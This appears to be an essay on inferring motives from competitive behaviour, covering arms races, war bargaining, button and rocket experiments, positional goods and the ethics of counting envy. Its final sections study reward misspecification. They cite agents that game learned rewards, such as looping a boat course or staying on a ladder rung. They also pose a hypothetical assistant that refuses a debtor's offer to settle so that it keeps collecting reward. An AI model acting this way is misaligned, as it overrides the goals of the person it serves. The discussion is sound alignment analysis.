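| 100% | 20% |
| 90% | 22% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 71% |

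If frightened states arm 90 per cent of the time, an arsenal is little evidence that a state is greedy. A learner that assumes they arm only 10 per cent of the time will infer from the same arsenal that the state is probably greedy.

More observations can make the mistake worse. Suppose the state buys weapons again the next year, and the learner treats this as independent evidence. With q at 10 per cent, the learner's estimate rises from 71 to 96 per cent. But if the same fear caused both purchases, the second adds almost nothing. And if the learner advises a neighbouring state, its mistake will help to justify the fear, because a neighbour that believes it faces a greedy state will arm.

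Jervis gives an example from a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Senator Tom Connally suggested that no nation had cause to fear the treaty unless it was planning aggression. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, agreed, and said that any nation that objected should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. On this view, peaceful states never object, so an objection proves guilt. Jervis explains that a government reasons this way because it knows its own arms are for defence and assumes that everyone else knows it too. A learner trained on records of such hearings could pick up this assumption along with the facts.

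American opinion later shifted. In the 1970s, 36 per cent of military officers considered Soviet motives mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only about whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand. (The Soviet Union had changed in the meantime, so some of the shift may have nothing to do with correcting a mistake.)

A learner can also make the opposite error and mistake greed for fear. If only 10 per cent of safety-seekers would arm in some situation but the learner assumes 90 per cent would, it will put the chance of greed at 22 per cent when it should be 71 per cent. Jervis thinks the British made a similar mistake with Hitler. Partly because of their beliefs about the causes of the First World War, they thought he had limited and legitimate grievances, and their policy would have suited a Germany that was merely insecure.

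A learner therefore needs a good estimate of q, which depends on a state's position. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent because an aggressor would reveal itself long before it could threaten an island. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not safely wait. Its foreign minister, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise the politics of smaller states, which British leaders rejected. Austria looks more domineering than Britain from the record alone. Jervis attributes the difference to geography and to Austria's fear that revolutions abroad would spread.

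States can even seize land for safety, to protect what they already have, and then need more land to protect what they seized. Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he found a new area that Britain had to guard because it protected the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further from India. A learner inferring Britain's values from the changing map would conclude that it always wanted more land.

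### Whether a peaceful state can prove it

Andrew Kydd argued in 1997 that states that want only safety can usually signal this to others. His model, as Baliga and Sjöström describe it, has just two kinds of state, greedy ones and security-seekers. If greedy states are rare enough, security-seekers have no reason to arm, and fear doesn't spread from state to state. Others can then tell which kind a state is by how heavily it arms early on.

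A signal of peaceful intent works only if greedy states are less willing to send it than states that only seek safety. Suppose that 60 per cent of safety-seekers would let foreign inspectors into their bases, but only 5 per cent of greedy states would. A learner that initially put the chance that a state was greedy at 20 per cent would lower it to about 2 per cent after seeing the state admit inspectors.

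John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), doubts that states can ever be sure enough of one another for this to work. No higher authority protects them, all great powers can harm each other, and none can be certain what the others intend. He concludes that even a great power that wants only to survive will try to gain as much power as it can. That puts q close to 100 per cent, so the pursuit of power is no evidence of greed. If Kydd is right, a learner can infer much more from a state's decision to arm, because a peaceful state could have shown restraint instead.

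The fact that a state's intentions can change over time partly supports Mearsheimer. Jervis notes that leaders who are satisfied with the status quo can't bind their successors, so a learner that correctly infers a government's values may still be wrong about the state five years later. But states respond differently to the same opportunities, and structure alone can't explain why.

Talk is the cheapest signal, and it ought to be worthless. Every government wants its neighbour to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, so every government should claim to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless find an equilibrium in which talk helps. The toughest states and the most peaceable ones all send a conciliatory message. States in between, which care most about doing the same as their neighbour, send an aggressive one. What follows depends on the pair of messages:

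- If both are conciliatory, peaceable states stay unarmed, while the toughest arm and take advantage of them.
- If both are aggressive, neither state arms, because each now knows that the other isn't one of the toughest.
- If the messages differ, both arm.

When hostile states are rare enough, this exchange reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero. It also makes what a state says a poor guide to what it wants, because the toughest states say the same things as the gentlest. Baliga and Sjöström see this pattern in history. In 1935, Hitler signed an agreement limiting the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of the British one, which he had no intention of respecting. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded very successful arms control talks with it.

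### War without a taste for it

War is harder to explain than an arms race, because it destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, shows that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* illustrates the argument with two states, Strongland and Weakville, where Strongland has an 80 per cent chance of winning. If the territory at stake is worth 100 and each side would suffer losses worth 10 in a war, fighting is worth 70 on average to Strongland and 10 to Weakville, so both prefer any division that gives Strongland between 70 and 90.

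Spite narrows this range, but only a lot of spite closes it. If both sides have a rivalry weight of k = 0.5, any division that gives Strongland between about 77 and 83 is still acceptable to both. At k = 1, only a division that gives it exactly 80 is, and above k = 1 no division is. So a learner that attributes a war to moderate hatred hasn't explained it, because two states that moderately hate each other should still have settled.

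Fearon finds essentially two reasons why rational leaders might fail to settle, one of which is private information. Say Weakville has a secret weapon and knows its real chance of winning is 50 per cent. It now wants at least 40, Strongland still wants at least 70, and there is only 100 to divide. Weakville can't solve this just by announcing the weapon, because it would make the same announcement if it were bluffing.

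The other reason is that states can't always commit to keeping a bargain. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, turned this into a two-stage experiment with the same sum to divide in each stage. In each stage a rising player proposes a division, and a declining player accepts it or fights for the whole of both sums. Suppose, for illustration, that each sum is 100, fighting costs each player 20, and the declining player would win 80 per cent of the time now but only 20 per cent later.

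Fighting now is worth 140 to the declining player. Peace would give it at most 100 in the first stage, and it can expect nothing once the rising player is stronger, so it fights. Both would be better off if the rising player could bind itself to hand over 50 in the second stage. The declining player would then end up with 150 instead of 140, and the rising player with 50 instead of 20.

Only the declining player could start a war in this experiment, so nobody had to fear being attacked. Players fought less often when the rising player could commit itself, when the two could exchange messages, and when the same pair met repeatedly, though the ability to commit made much less difference than the theory predicts. Players sometimes kept the peace when a calculating player would have fought, and sometimes did the reverse. The essay on advanced AI argues that the commitment problem in particular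 could lead to a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligent AI.

### Experiments that remove the fear

If people attack because they are afraid, they should stop when the other side can't hurt them. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) tested this with pairs of participants at separate computers. Each participant had 1,500 yen and 60 seconds to decide whether to press a button. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, destroyed 1,000 yen of the other person's money and disabled their button. If neither pressed, both kept all their money.

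About half of the participants pressed. In another version, only one of the two people had a working button, and one person in 26 used it.

This is strong evidence about k. Someone with the only working button can pay 100 yen to destroy 1,000, which is worth doing if their k is above 0.1. If the other 25 people chose without error, none of them had a k above 0.1. A learner that was trained only on the two-button version and did not account for fear would have inferred that half of the participants did. With only 26 people, however, the true rate of unprovoked attacks could be as high as about 20 per cent.

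Even a modest fear of being attacked can make it worthwhile to attack. If each person has an even chance of being faster when both press, somebody who cares only about money should press when the chance of an attack is above 18 per cent. About half of the participants did attack, so those who were afraid were right to be, even though hardly any of the people they faced would have attacked a harmless partner.

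In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a later experiment with lower stakes, 176 Japanese students played with 1,000 yen each and an attack destroyed 500. Only 19 per cent of them pressed. By the same calculation, a player who cares only about money would need to think the chance of being attacked was at least one third before pressing.

The 2017 experiment had no version with a single button, so the evidence about motives comes from a questionnaire. The students compared an outcome in which nobody pressed with one in which they pressed first and ended up with 900 yen while the other had 500. Among the 34 attackers, 17 would have been happier if nobody had pressed, 12 would have been equally happy, and 5 preferred the successful attack. No one who had held back preferred it. Attackers also said they had worried more about being beaten to the button, averaging 5.5 on a seven-point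 scale compared with 3.7 for the others. But people may not admit to spite, and fear is a respectable excuse after an attack. The 12 who would have been equally happy are also hard to classify, since somebody who cared only about money would have preferred the extra 100 yen.

Disliking the other side made no visible difference. The students were grouped by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and they attacked members of their own group and the other group at exactly the same rate. In another variant of the game, reported in *Does the Presence of Immigrants Increase Perceived Threat*, 1,153 Japanese participants showed no significant rise in defensive behaviour when they faced an immigrant.

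Experimenters can also raise the fear instead of removing it. In two experiments in *Preemptive Strikes*, a higher risk of being attacked led to more attacks, in one case partly because the risk reduced people's hope. Song (2023), in *Preemptive Strikes or not*, found a less consistent pattern when people played as members of groups. Threat didn't change how often they attacked in the first of three experiments, but it did in the other two, which added punishments or leaders to the groups.

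### Many rounds, and rockets

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), pairs of players earned money over many rounds, and in any round one player could strike the other. The victim lost everything earned so far and most of what they could have earned later, and could no longer strike back. Striking brought no money, yet as many as 80 per cent of people did it. Abbink and de Haan used four versions of the game to separate spite from the fear of spite. They found a strong fear of "pure nastiness" but none of the nastiness itself. Trust between the players could reduce the hostility considerably.

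*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) added weapons. In each of twelve rounds, each player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery and could buy one rocket for a dollar. A strike cost 1.50 dollars and succeeded only if the attacker had more rockets. If the two players had the same number, a strike ruined both. They had one last chance to strike after the twelfth round. Players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would never have bought a rocket.

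| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 |
| Players can't see each other's rockets | 3 of 29 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 |
| One starts half a rocket ahead, and the two can trade | 7 of 26 |

The students all came from the same university pool, so there is no reason to think that one group was much more aggressive than another. Yet the share of pairs with a strike ranged from 10 to 70 per cent across groups. (The student who made one of the three strikes with hidden rockets later admitted it was a mistake.) A learner that estimated aggression from how often people struck would mostly be measuring what they could see and who was ahead.

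People struck less when rockets were hidden, but they didn't spend less on them. They bought about 7.6 rockets each, compared with 7.2 when both sides could see them. A learner looking only at arsenals would have seen hardly any difference between the more peaceful version and the more violent one.

Some players may have struck to save money rather than out of fear or spite. A strike ends the race and costs less than two rockets, so it can be cheaper for a player who expects the race to continue.

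The last chance to strike is more revealing, because no later round remained to fear and a player with more rockets was already safe from the other. A strike could only cost the striker 1.50 and wipe out the other player's earnings. According to Abbink and colleagues' figures for the version with visible rockets, five pairs reached this point with unequal arsenals, and the stronger player struck in three of them. None of the three openly said afterwards that they had enjoyed hurting the other player. Five pairs are far too few to estimate a rate from, and after twelve tense rounds the strikers may have wanted to punish the other player. Still, the absence of nastiness in the earlier game doesn't seem to hold everywhere.

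### From students to states

The button games leave out gain, one of Hobbes's motives for attacking. An attacker destroys the other person's money but never gets any of it, so the games compare only safety and spite. The 2017 paper suggests that the near absence of attacks on people without a button is relevant to Japan's debate about its constitution, which restricts the use of military force. Supporters of the restriction believe that it promotes peace, and opponents believe that it tempts potential enemies. But the opponents mostly worry about a neighbour that wants something from Japan, and players in the games can't take anything from each other.

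The students were also strangers with no shared history who decided alone and in secret, whereas states remember earlier wars. A group may approve of an attack that its members would think wrong to carry out individually, and a leader can use the group's fear to justify it.

A state also consists of many people, who do not share a single k. A leader may want prestige or to win the next election, and an arms manufacturer may want a contract. A conscript may only want to avoid prison, and a citizen who supports the war may believe the country is about to be invaded. A learner that attributed the war to what "the nation" wanted would average motives that have little in common and give a conscript's obedience the same weight as a general's choice.

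It could even attribute an act to the wrong people. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) separates three ways two powers can misjudge each other, using ancient Athens and Sparta as its example. Sparta might be unsure what the Athenian leaders wanted or how strong their navy was. It might misread a move, for instance if a junior commander or an ally of Athens acted more aggressively than those leaders wanted. Or Athens might build ships only to keep things as they were, believing Sparta understood this, while Sparta saw the ships as a threat.

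## Positional goods, where rank may be a means or an end

Households can also get into arms races over cars, clothes and school places. A positional good is one whose worth to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for things like a Rembrandt painting or an elite private education, which technology can't make plentiful. He contrasted them with material goods such as flushing toilets, which are just as useful when everybody has one.

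Hirsch argued that economic growth can't satisfy people's wishes for distinction, exclusive access or leadership, and that these wishes take up more of life as people get richer. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a review of Hirsch's book, compares the result to a crowd at a circus. One man stands on tiptoe to see better, soon everyone does the same, and nobody has a better view than before.

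In *The Demand for Unobservable and Other Nonpositional Goods* (1985), the Cornell economist Robert Frank points out that we know what cars our acquaintances drive but not what insurance they buy. If rank matters, people will spend more on cars and less on insurance than they otherwise would.

Frank's later lecture *Are Positional Externalities Different?* uses interview suits as an example. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are after the same job and own suits that cost 200, 300 and 400. Ana buys one for 500 to look the smartest, so Ben buys one for 600 and Carla one for 700. Together they have spent 1,800, and they still rank in the same order. They need not enjoy outdressing each other to do this, because they all want the job. Frank argues that this kind of spending imposes real costs on other people as well as bad feelings.

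People who want rank as a means to something else can easily be mistaken for envious. Legal Planet's *The Environment as a Non-Positional Good* (2010) cites research in which people preferred a $300,000 house in a city where the median house price was $200,000 to a $400,000 house where the median was $600,000. Some of them may dislike having richer neighbours. But parents also want places in the better schools, and to get them they need a better house than other parents have.

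Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accuses Hirsch of the opposite mistake, seeing contests for rank everywhere. Only 500 people can run Fortune 500 companies, but the total number of companies isn't fixed. Employers in many skilled professions are always looking for more people, so somebody who trains for one of those professions may simply want the work.

### A game of status

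Hopkins and Kornienko, in *Running to Keep in the Same Place* (2004), work out what happens if people do care about rank. Each person divides an income z between x, spending that others can see, and y, everything else. In a simple case of their model,

utility = x × y × (1 + rank),

where rank is the share of people who spend less than she does on visible goods. Suppose incomes run evenly from 20,000 to 40,000. If ranks were fixed, everyone would spend half their income on visible goods, because an even split makes x × y as large as possible. Richer people would still spend more than poorer ones, so this would also put everyone in order of income.

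The arrangement is unstable, for the following reasons:

1. A woman with 30,000 spends 15,000 on visible goods and is ahead of half the population.
2. If she alone raises this to 16,000, she passes everyone with an income between 30,000 and 32,000, who make up a tenth of the population. Her x × y falls by 0.4 per cent, but 1 + rank rises from 1.5 to 1.6, or by 6.7 per cent.
3. The people she has passed can do the same, and so can those above them. Spending rises until a little more rank costs as much as it is worth.
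4. The poorest person comes last anyway, so she has no reason to spend more than half.

In equilibrium, spending satisfies

(1/y − 1/x) × x′(z) = g(z) / (1 + G(z)).

Here G(z) is the share of people with incomes below z, g(z) is how thickly incomes cluster around z, and x′(z) is how fast visible spending rises with income. The left side is the proportional loss from imitating someone slightly richer, and the right side is the proportional gain from the higher rank. Solving the equation upwards from the poorest person gives the figures below. The last column shows how much income each person could give up under the even split and still be as well off as in equilibrium.

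| Income | Share of people below | Visible spending, even split | Visible spending, equilibrium | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 22,000 | 10% | 11,000 | 13,600 | 600 |
| 30,000 | 50% | 15,000 | 19,800 | 1,600 |
| 40,000 | 100% | 20,000 | 26,600 | 2,300 |

Everyone has the same rank in both arrangements, but everyone above the bottom rank is worse off in equilibrium. Most of these people spend nearly two thirds of their income on visible goods. A learner whose model left out rank would infer that they value cars and clothes about twice as much as everything else, when apart from rank they value the two equally.

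An earlier version of the paper, Hopkins and Kornienko (2002), adds that people in a more equal society with lower incomes spend more on visible goods and are worse off. When incomes are close together, a person can overtake many others by spending a little more. A learner comparing two countries could therefore mistake a difference in the spread of incomes for a difference in vanity.

### Saving for a son's marriage

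In that model the taste for rank is an assumption. Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite (1991), in *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth*, a draft of an article they published in 1992, show how people without any such taste could behave as if they had one. The people in their model care about what they and their descendants consume and about whom they marry. Women differ in some trait that men value, and they prefer richer men, so the richest son marries the most sought-after woman and so on down. (The model gives only the men wealth to pass on and counts only sons' welfare, which keeps the mathematics simple.)

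A stripped-down example shows the effect. Every father has 100 to divide between himself and his son, and his utility is

log(his consumption) + log(his son's consumption) + 0.1 × the son's match,

with matches running from 0 to 1. If wealth had no effect on marriage, each father would leave his son 50. In equilibrium, the father whose son makes the worst match still leaves 50, the one whose son makes the middle match leaves 61, and the one whose son makes the best match leaves about 65. Because the fathers start with equal wealth, any of them could copy any other, so they must all end up equally well off. The extra saving therefore uses up everything that the better matches are worth.

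The father who keeps 39 and leaves 61 values his son's consumption as much as his own, though the split makes it look as if he values it more than one and a half times as much. In the full model, which runs over many generations, the competition makes nearly all families save more, and no family's wealth rank ever changes.

Cole and colleagues also describe a society where people inherit their status and a family loses it for good if a son marries outside his rank. This arrangement is stable only under certain conditions, but when it holds, money can't buy a better match, and people with the same wants don't save extra. A learner that treated saving as a direct measure of patience would infer that the two societies differ in patience. Cole and colleagues drew this kind of comparison to explain why countries grow at different rates without assuming that their people want different things.

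The argument extends to college places and jobs. Hopkins and Kornienko (2009), in *Which Inequality?*, study contests in which better performers get better prizes. They note that because payoffs rise with rank, a contestant might appear to an outside observer to care about relative position. Their results suggest a way to check whether the contestant values rank itself. When the prizes become more alike, contestants of low and middle rank compete less, but someone who wanted the rank itself would have no reason to do so.

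### Sons, daughters and savings in China

China provides a test of the marriage explanation. Selective abortion left many more boys than girls, and household saving rose steeply as those boys grew up. Wei and Zhang (2011), in *The Competitive Saving Motive*, proposed that parents were saving to make their sons more attractive as husbands.

They compared regions to see whether saving rose more where the surplus of young men grew more. They also compared households and found that families with a son saved more in places with a larger surplus. In a later review, Wei and Zhang (2016) report that saving by families with unmarried daughters appears unrelated to the surplus, although saving in cities tends to rise with it. They attribute the city pattern to families with sons bidding up home prices, which means everyone else has to save more to buy a home. Where the surplus was larger, families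 with sons were also more likely to start businesses and take risky jobs. Wei and Zhang estimate that competition for wives could account for about half the rise in the household saving rate from 1990 to 2007.

That estimate is open to challenge because the surplus of boys didn't arise at random. It grew partly because the government limited births, which also gave parents a reason to save, since having fewer children means less support in old age. Choukhmane, Coeurdacier and Jin attribute at least 30 per cent of the rise in saving to this and related effects of the one-child policy. Wei and Zhang used differences in the fines for extra births to isolate the effect of the surplus, but the fines could also have affected saving by changing family size. The comparison of sons with daughters is more convincing, since a small family has one child either way. Even so, parents who took steps to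 have a son may save differently from other parents.

Evidence from India and South Korea supports the idea that families save to compete in the marriage market. Horioka and Terada-Hagiwara (2016) found that a surplus of young men was associated with lower household saving in India, where the bride's family pays a dowry, and with higher saving in South Korea, where the groom's family bears more of the cost of marriage. A general taste for thrift or wealth wouldn't explain this difference.

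An assistant that assumed the Chinese families were natural savers might find each of them a better savings plan. Every son would then be richer, but the number of women they could marry would stay the same.

### Asking people about rank

People may still want rank for its own sake. Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is More Always Better?*, asked 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year and others $25,000; in the other, they would earn $100,000 and others $200,000. About half chose the first, giving up half the income to be ahead of others.

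With a rivalry weight of k, the first world is better if 50 − 25k is more than 100 − 200k, so k must be above about 0.29. But choosing the first world doesn't show whether someone enjoys being ahead or only hates being behind. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, someone with an α of 0.6 and a β of 0 would also choose it, though she would be even happier if everybody earned $100,000.

The answers vary with the good. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, a summary of several surveys, reports that people cared most about their rank in attractiveness and intelligence and least about their rank in vacation time. Solnick and Hemenway's survey, published in 2005, found health and safety among the least positional goods and no significant effect of age, gender or income. Solnick later found that Americans want to be "just ahead of the Joneses", according to University of Vermont's *Behavioral Economist Sara Solnick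 Discusses Results of Latest Survey*.

Researchers have found similar concerns about rank outside Harvard, but with a less clear division between goods where rank matters and goods where it doesn't. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman asked students in Costa Rica comparable questions in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (2005). Most cared about relative income, but they also cared about relative amounts of vacation and insurance, and about the absolute quality of their car and house. In a representative Swedish sample, Carlsson and colleagues (2007) found strong concern for rank in income and cars, and possibly none in leisure.

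These people's answers had no real consequences for them. They may also have answered out of habit, despite the questionnaire's assumptions about prices, because in real life a higher income than other people's buys a better school place.

Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, used reports of happiness instead of imaginary choices. He matched about 10,000 Americans to average earnings in their area and found that, among people with the same income, those in higher-earning areas reported being less happy. The effect was about as large as that of an equal fall in their own income, and it was stronger among people who socialised more with their neighbours. Luttmer concluded that people probably do care about relative consumption, which would mean a k close to 1 towards the average neighbour. Yet many people pay extra to live in rich areas, so a learner that observed only house purchases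 would infer that they like having rich neighbours.

*The Power of Positional Concerns* (2008) found that professional athletes who earned less than average performed worse as the gap widened. This could reflect resentment of unfair pay rather than a wish to outrank others.

Even an intrinsic wish for rank may have started as a means. Frank (2005) argues that in early famines there was always some food, and the people with more resources than others got it. Those who cared most about their relative position would have worked hardest for it and survived more often. If so, their descendants could want rank for its own sake, even where it no longer brings them anything. This account is plausible but hard to test.

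### Paying to make others poorer

*Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) reports an experiment in which people in groups of four won money by betting. The experimenters gave some of them extra cash and let them place larger bets. Everyone could then pay to destroy others' winnings anonymously, at a price of between 0.02 and 0.25 for each unit destroyed. About 62 per cent did, and roughly half of all the winnings was destroyed.

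Under the formula, this is worth doing only if k is above the price. Yet at a similar price, hardly anyone in the button game attacked a harmless partner. Zizzo and Oswald's participants had two further reasons to act. Some winners had an unearned advantage, and the poorer players mostly targeted the rich. The richer players, who could expect to lose money themselves, may have been retaliating in advance.

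In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2011) removed the unequal start. Each of two people could pay a small sum to destroy part of the other's money. About 11 per cent did so when the victim would know who was responsible, and about 26 per cent did when chance sometimes destroyed the money anyway, so the victim couldn't be sure. Some people evidently have a positive k but hide it when others can see, so a learner that studies only public behaviour will underestimate k.

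The costly choices are better evidence than the surveys that intrinsic rivalry exists, because the people who made them lost real money. They are less useful for judging how strong it is outside the laboratory, because the sums were small and the experiment mainly let people destroy money. The contests for a worthless prize limited people's options in a similar way. The surveys use realistic sums, but respondents lose nothing by overstating their feelings.

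### Whether to count envy

Suppose a learner has established that Ana and Ben each have a positive k. If it tries to maximise the sum of their utilities, it gets

(Ana's gain − k × Ben's gain) + (Ben's gain − k × Ana's gain) = (1 − k) × (Ana's gain + Ben's gain).

When k = 1, the sum is always zero, so the learner has no reason to prefer a world where both people do well to one where both starve. When k is above 1, as it is for the two members of the "hateful society", the learner would try to make both of them poor.

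In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the utilitarian economist John Harsanyi argued that we should exclude such wishes, along with all other clearly antisocial preferences, when we add up what people want. These include sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Excluding them sets k to zero in the formula. He reasoned that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. He thought a hostile person still belongs to the moral community, but his hostile preferences shouldn't count.

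One objection is that Harsanyi also held that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for that person. If Ana is miserable because Ben is richer, her misery is as real as any other, and excluding it means overruling her judgment of what is good for her. Harsanyi would reply that we can care about Ana morally without helping her bring Ben down. This seems right for an assistant, which could still help her feel better in some other way.

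Deciding which wishes are antisocial is harder. The people who destroyed undeserved winnings may have been envious, or they may have been objecting to an unfair rule. Resentment of a colleague's higher pay is often partly a complaint about injustice, and a learner that discarded it as envy would favour people who are already better off. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting any preference about what other people get. His approach avoids judging motives, but it also excludes kind wishes for others.

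Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on AI systems that learn human preferences, takes up Harsanyi's proposal in *Human Compatible* (2019). He gives each person a weight C for caring about another's well-being and adds weights for envy, E, and pride, P. Ana's utility is then

her well-being + C × Ben's − E × (Ben's − hers) + P × (hers − Ben's).

Collecting the terms gives

(1 + E + P) × her well-being + (C − E − P) × Ben's.

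Like sadism, envy and pride therefore make Ana better off when Ben is worse off. Russell thinks machines should ignore sadism, but he is less sure about envy and pride, because they are so common and matter so much to how people see themselves.

Removing them may also be beyond what a learner can do. Dividing Russell's formula by 1 + E + P shows that

k = (E + P − C) / (1 + E + P).

Suppose Ana has C = 0.5, E = 0.25 and P = 0.25. Her k is zero, so she acts like someone with no feelings about Ben. Without her envy and pride, she would give up 1 for Ben to gain 3. A learner that infers only k can't remove the envy and pride while keeping the kindness.

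### Ranks add up to a constant

A learner can't give everyone a higher rank, whatever it decides about the ethics. If n people hold places 1 to n, the places always add up to n(n + 1)/2, so anyone who moves up pushes someone else down. For five neighbours the total is 15. If five assistants each spent their owner's money trying to move that owner up a place, the total would still be 15.

Harvard Magazine reports a similar concern from Solnick and Hemenway about cosmetic surgery. If people want to look better than others, each operation raises the standard for everyone else, and insurance coverage for surgery might make everyone pay just to keep the same relative position.

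A ranking has a fixed set of places, but their total value to people can depend on who gets which place. If Ana longs to be first and Ben hardly cares, putting Ana first makes the total higher. But once Ben knows that the learner works this way, he has a reason to exaggerate how much he cares, as he did with the gardening robot. Having more than one ranking is more promising. Ana can be the best singer in the street and Ben the best chess player, and each may care most about the contest they are winning.

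People can also agree to compete less. In the example with visible spending, returning to the even split would leave every rank unchanged and make everyone above the bottom better off. The same is true for contestants in the contests for prizes, so a learner can recommend restraint without knowing whether people want rank for itself. But employers and others who benefit from the contestants' effort might lose.

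Restraint doesn't always benefit everyone when people care about how far ahead others are. Hopkins (2021), in *Cardinal Sins?*, finds that if people enjoy being ahead and hate being behind, the plan that maximises total welfare makes everyone better off. If they hate being behind but feel compassion for those below them, that plan can make the rich worse off. Hopkins compares the rich in this case to a factory that pollutes a river but isn't harmed by the pollution.

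An assistant that serves only one person can't bring about such an agreement. If it persuaded the woman with 30,000 to spend 15,000 on visible goods while everyone else kept to the equilibrium, she would go from outranking half the population to outranking about 18 per cent, and be worse off by her own standards.

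## An assistant that takes winning for the goal

A chess player who captures her opponent's queen does it to win the game. A designer can tell a computer exactly what that goal is. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives a reward of 1 to every won position, −1 to every lost one and 0 to all the others. Outside board games, a learner usually has to infer the goal from behaviour. This is hard when people compete for reasons other than winning, as when states arm because they are afraid or parents outbid their neighbours to get a school place.

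*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a situation in which mistaking a means for an end, even slightly, leads to the worst possible behaviour. In chess, by contrast, an assistant that got a small extra reward for each captured queen would probably still win plenty of games.

### Three states

Their example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0. The instrumental state has a reward of −1, so every step there is a cost. The terminal state has a large reward, M. At each step the assistant chooses whether to move or stay:

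- From the common state, a move succeeds only with a small probability ε, and it leads to the instrumental state.
- From the instrumental state, a move always leads to the terminal state.
- From the terminal state, the assistant always goes straight back to the common state.

The assistant can stay in the common state or the instrumental state indefinitely. The person it works for wants the highest average reward per step in the long run.

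Let M = 20 and ε = 0.01. If the assistant always moves, a full round takes 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state and one in each of the others. Each round earns 20 − 1 = 19, so the average is 19/102, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible. The worst possible average is −1 per step, which results from staying in the instrumental state forever.

Now suppose that the learner gets one number wrong and gives the instrumental state a reward of 1 instead of −1.

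| What the assistant does | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Chooses at random | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stays in the instrumental state | 1 | −1 |

An assistant that maximises the learned reward will stay in the instrumental state, which is the worst thing it could do. The learned reward is 20 for the terminal state and 1 for the instrumental state, but the assistant can collect the 1 at every step and the 20 only about once in 102 steps.

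### How little it takes

Marklund and colleagues call this kind of error conflation. A state's reward is what the person gets from being there. Its long-run value also counts what the state leads to. Measured from the common state, the instrumental state has a long-run value of 18.6, because someone who is already there has skipped a wait of 100 steps, and a step is worth 0.186 on average. A learned reward conflates reward and value if it amounts to

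(1 − β) × reward + β × long-run value,

where β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and no more than 1. Rescaling the result or adding a constant makes no difference.

| State | Reward | Long-run value | Blend with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Terminal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

The blend in the last column is almost identical to the learned reward with the single wrong number. A β just over 0.06 is enough to make staying in the instrumental state look best. This threshold is roughly 1/M + ε, so it falls as the goal becomes more valuable and harder to reach. A slightly wrong assistant is therefore riskiest for people who badly want something that is hard to reach. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any degree of conflation, however small, the assistant will average −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

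### People choose with the future in mind

Learners can easily make this mistake. A common way to learn a reward function is to show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer. The standard method assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip and tend to choose the larger total. But somebody comparing two clips of chess will also look at who is ahead when each clip stops. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, therefore assume that people judge a clip by

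rewards during the clip + long-run value of the state where it ends.

If people choose this way, the standard method wrongly treats the second term as reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove this for clips that each show a single step from the same starting state. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward is the long-run value plus a constant, which means β is 1. In the example, the learner would give 18.6 to the instrumental state and 19.8 to the terminal state, and the assistant would stay in the instrumental state. With ε at 0.01, this happens whenever M is above about 1.01, so the goal doesn't need to be very valuable. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

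A similar failure occurred in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on rewards learned from people's comparisons. The learned reward was high while the agent climbed the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung. Designers can make the same mistake when they write a reward by hand. In a simulated boat race, designers gave an agent points for hitting targets along the course, and it drove in circles hitting the same targets without completing the lap.

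### A client who wants to settle

The model can be applied to a contest between people, as in this hypothetical case, which no one has tested. Ana runs a small firm, and Ben owes it money. She wants a settlement, but people like Ben tend to ignore her until she has some bargaining power, so in past disputes she has hired lawyers, gathered evidence and found other creditors to join her. An assistant learns from her choices between records of old disputes. She prefers records that stop when she has the upper hand, because a settlement usually follows, so the assistant learns a reward in which having the upper hand has some of the value of settling.

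Ana then lets the assistant handle the dispute with Ben. It collects more evidence and files more claims. When Ben offers to pay, it turns him down because accepting would end the dispute and the reward for being ahead.

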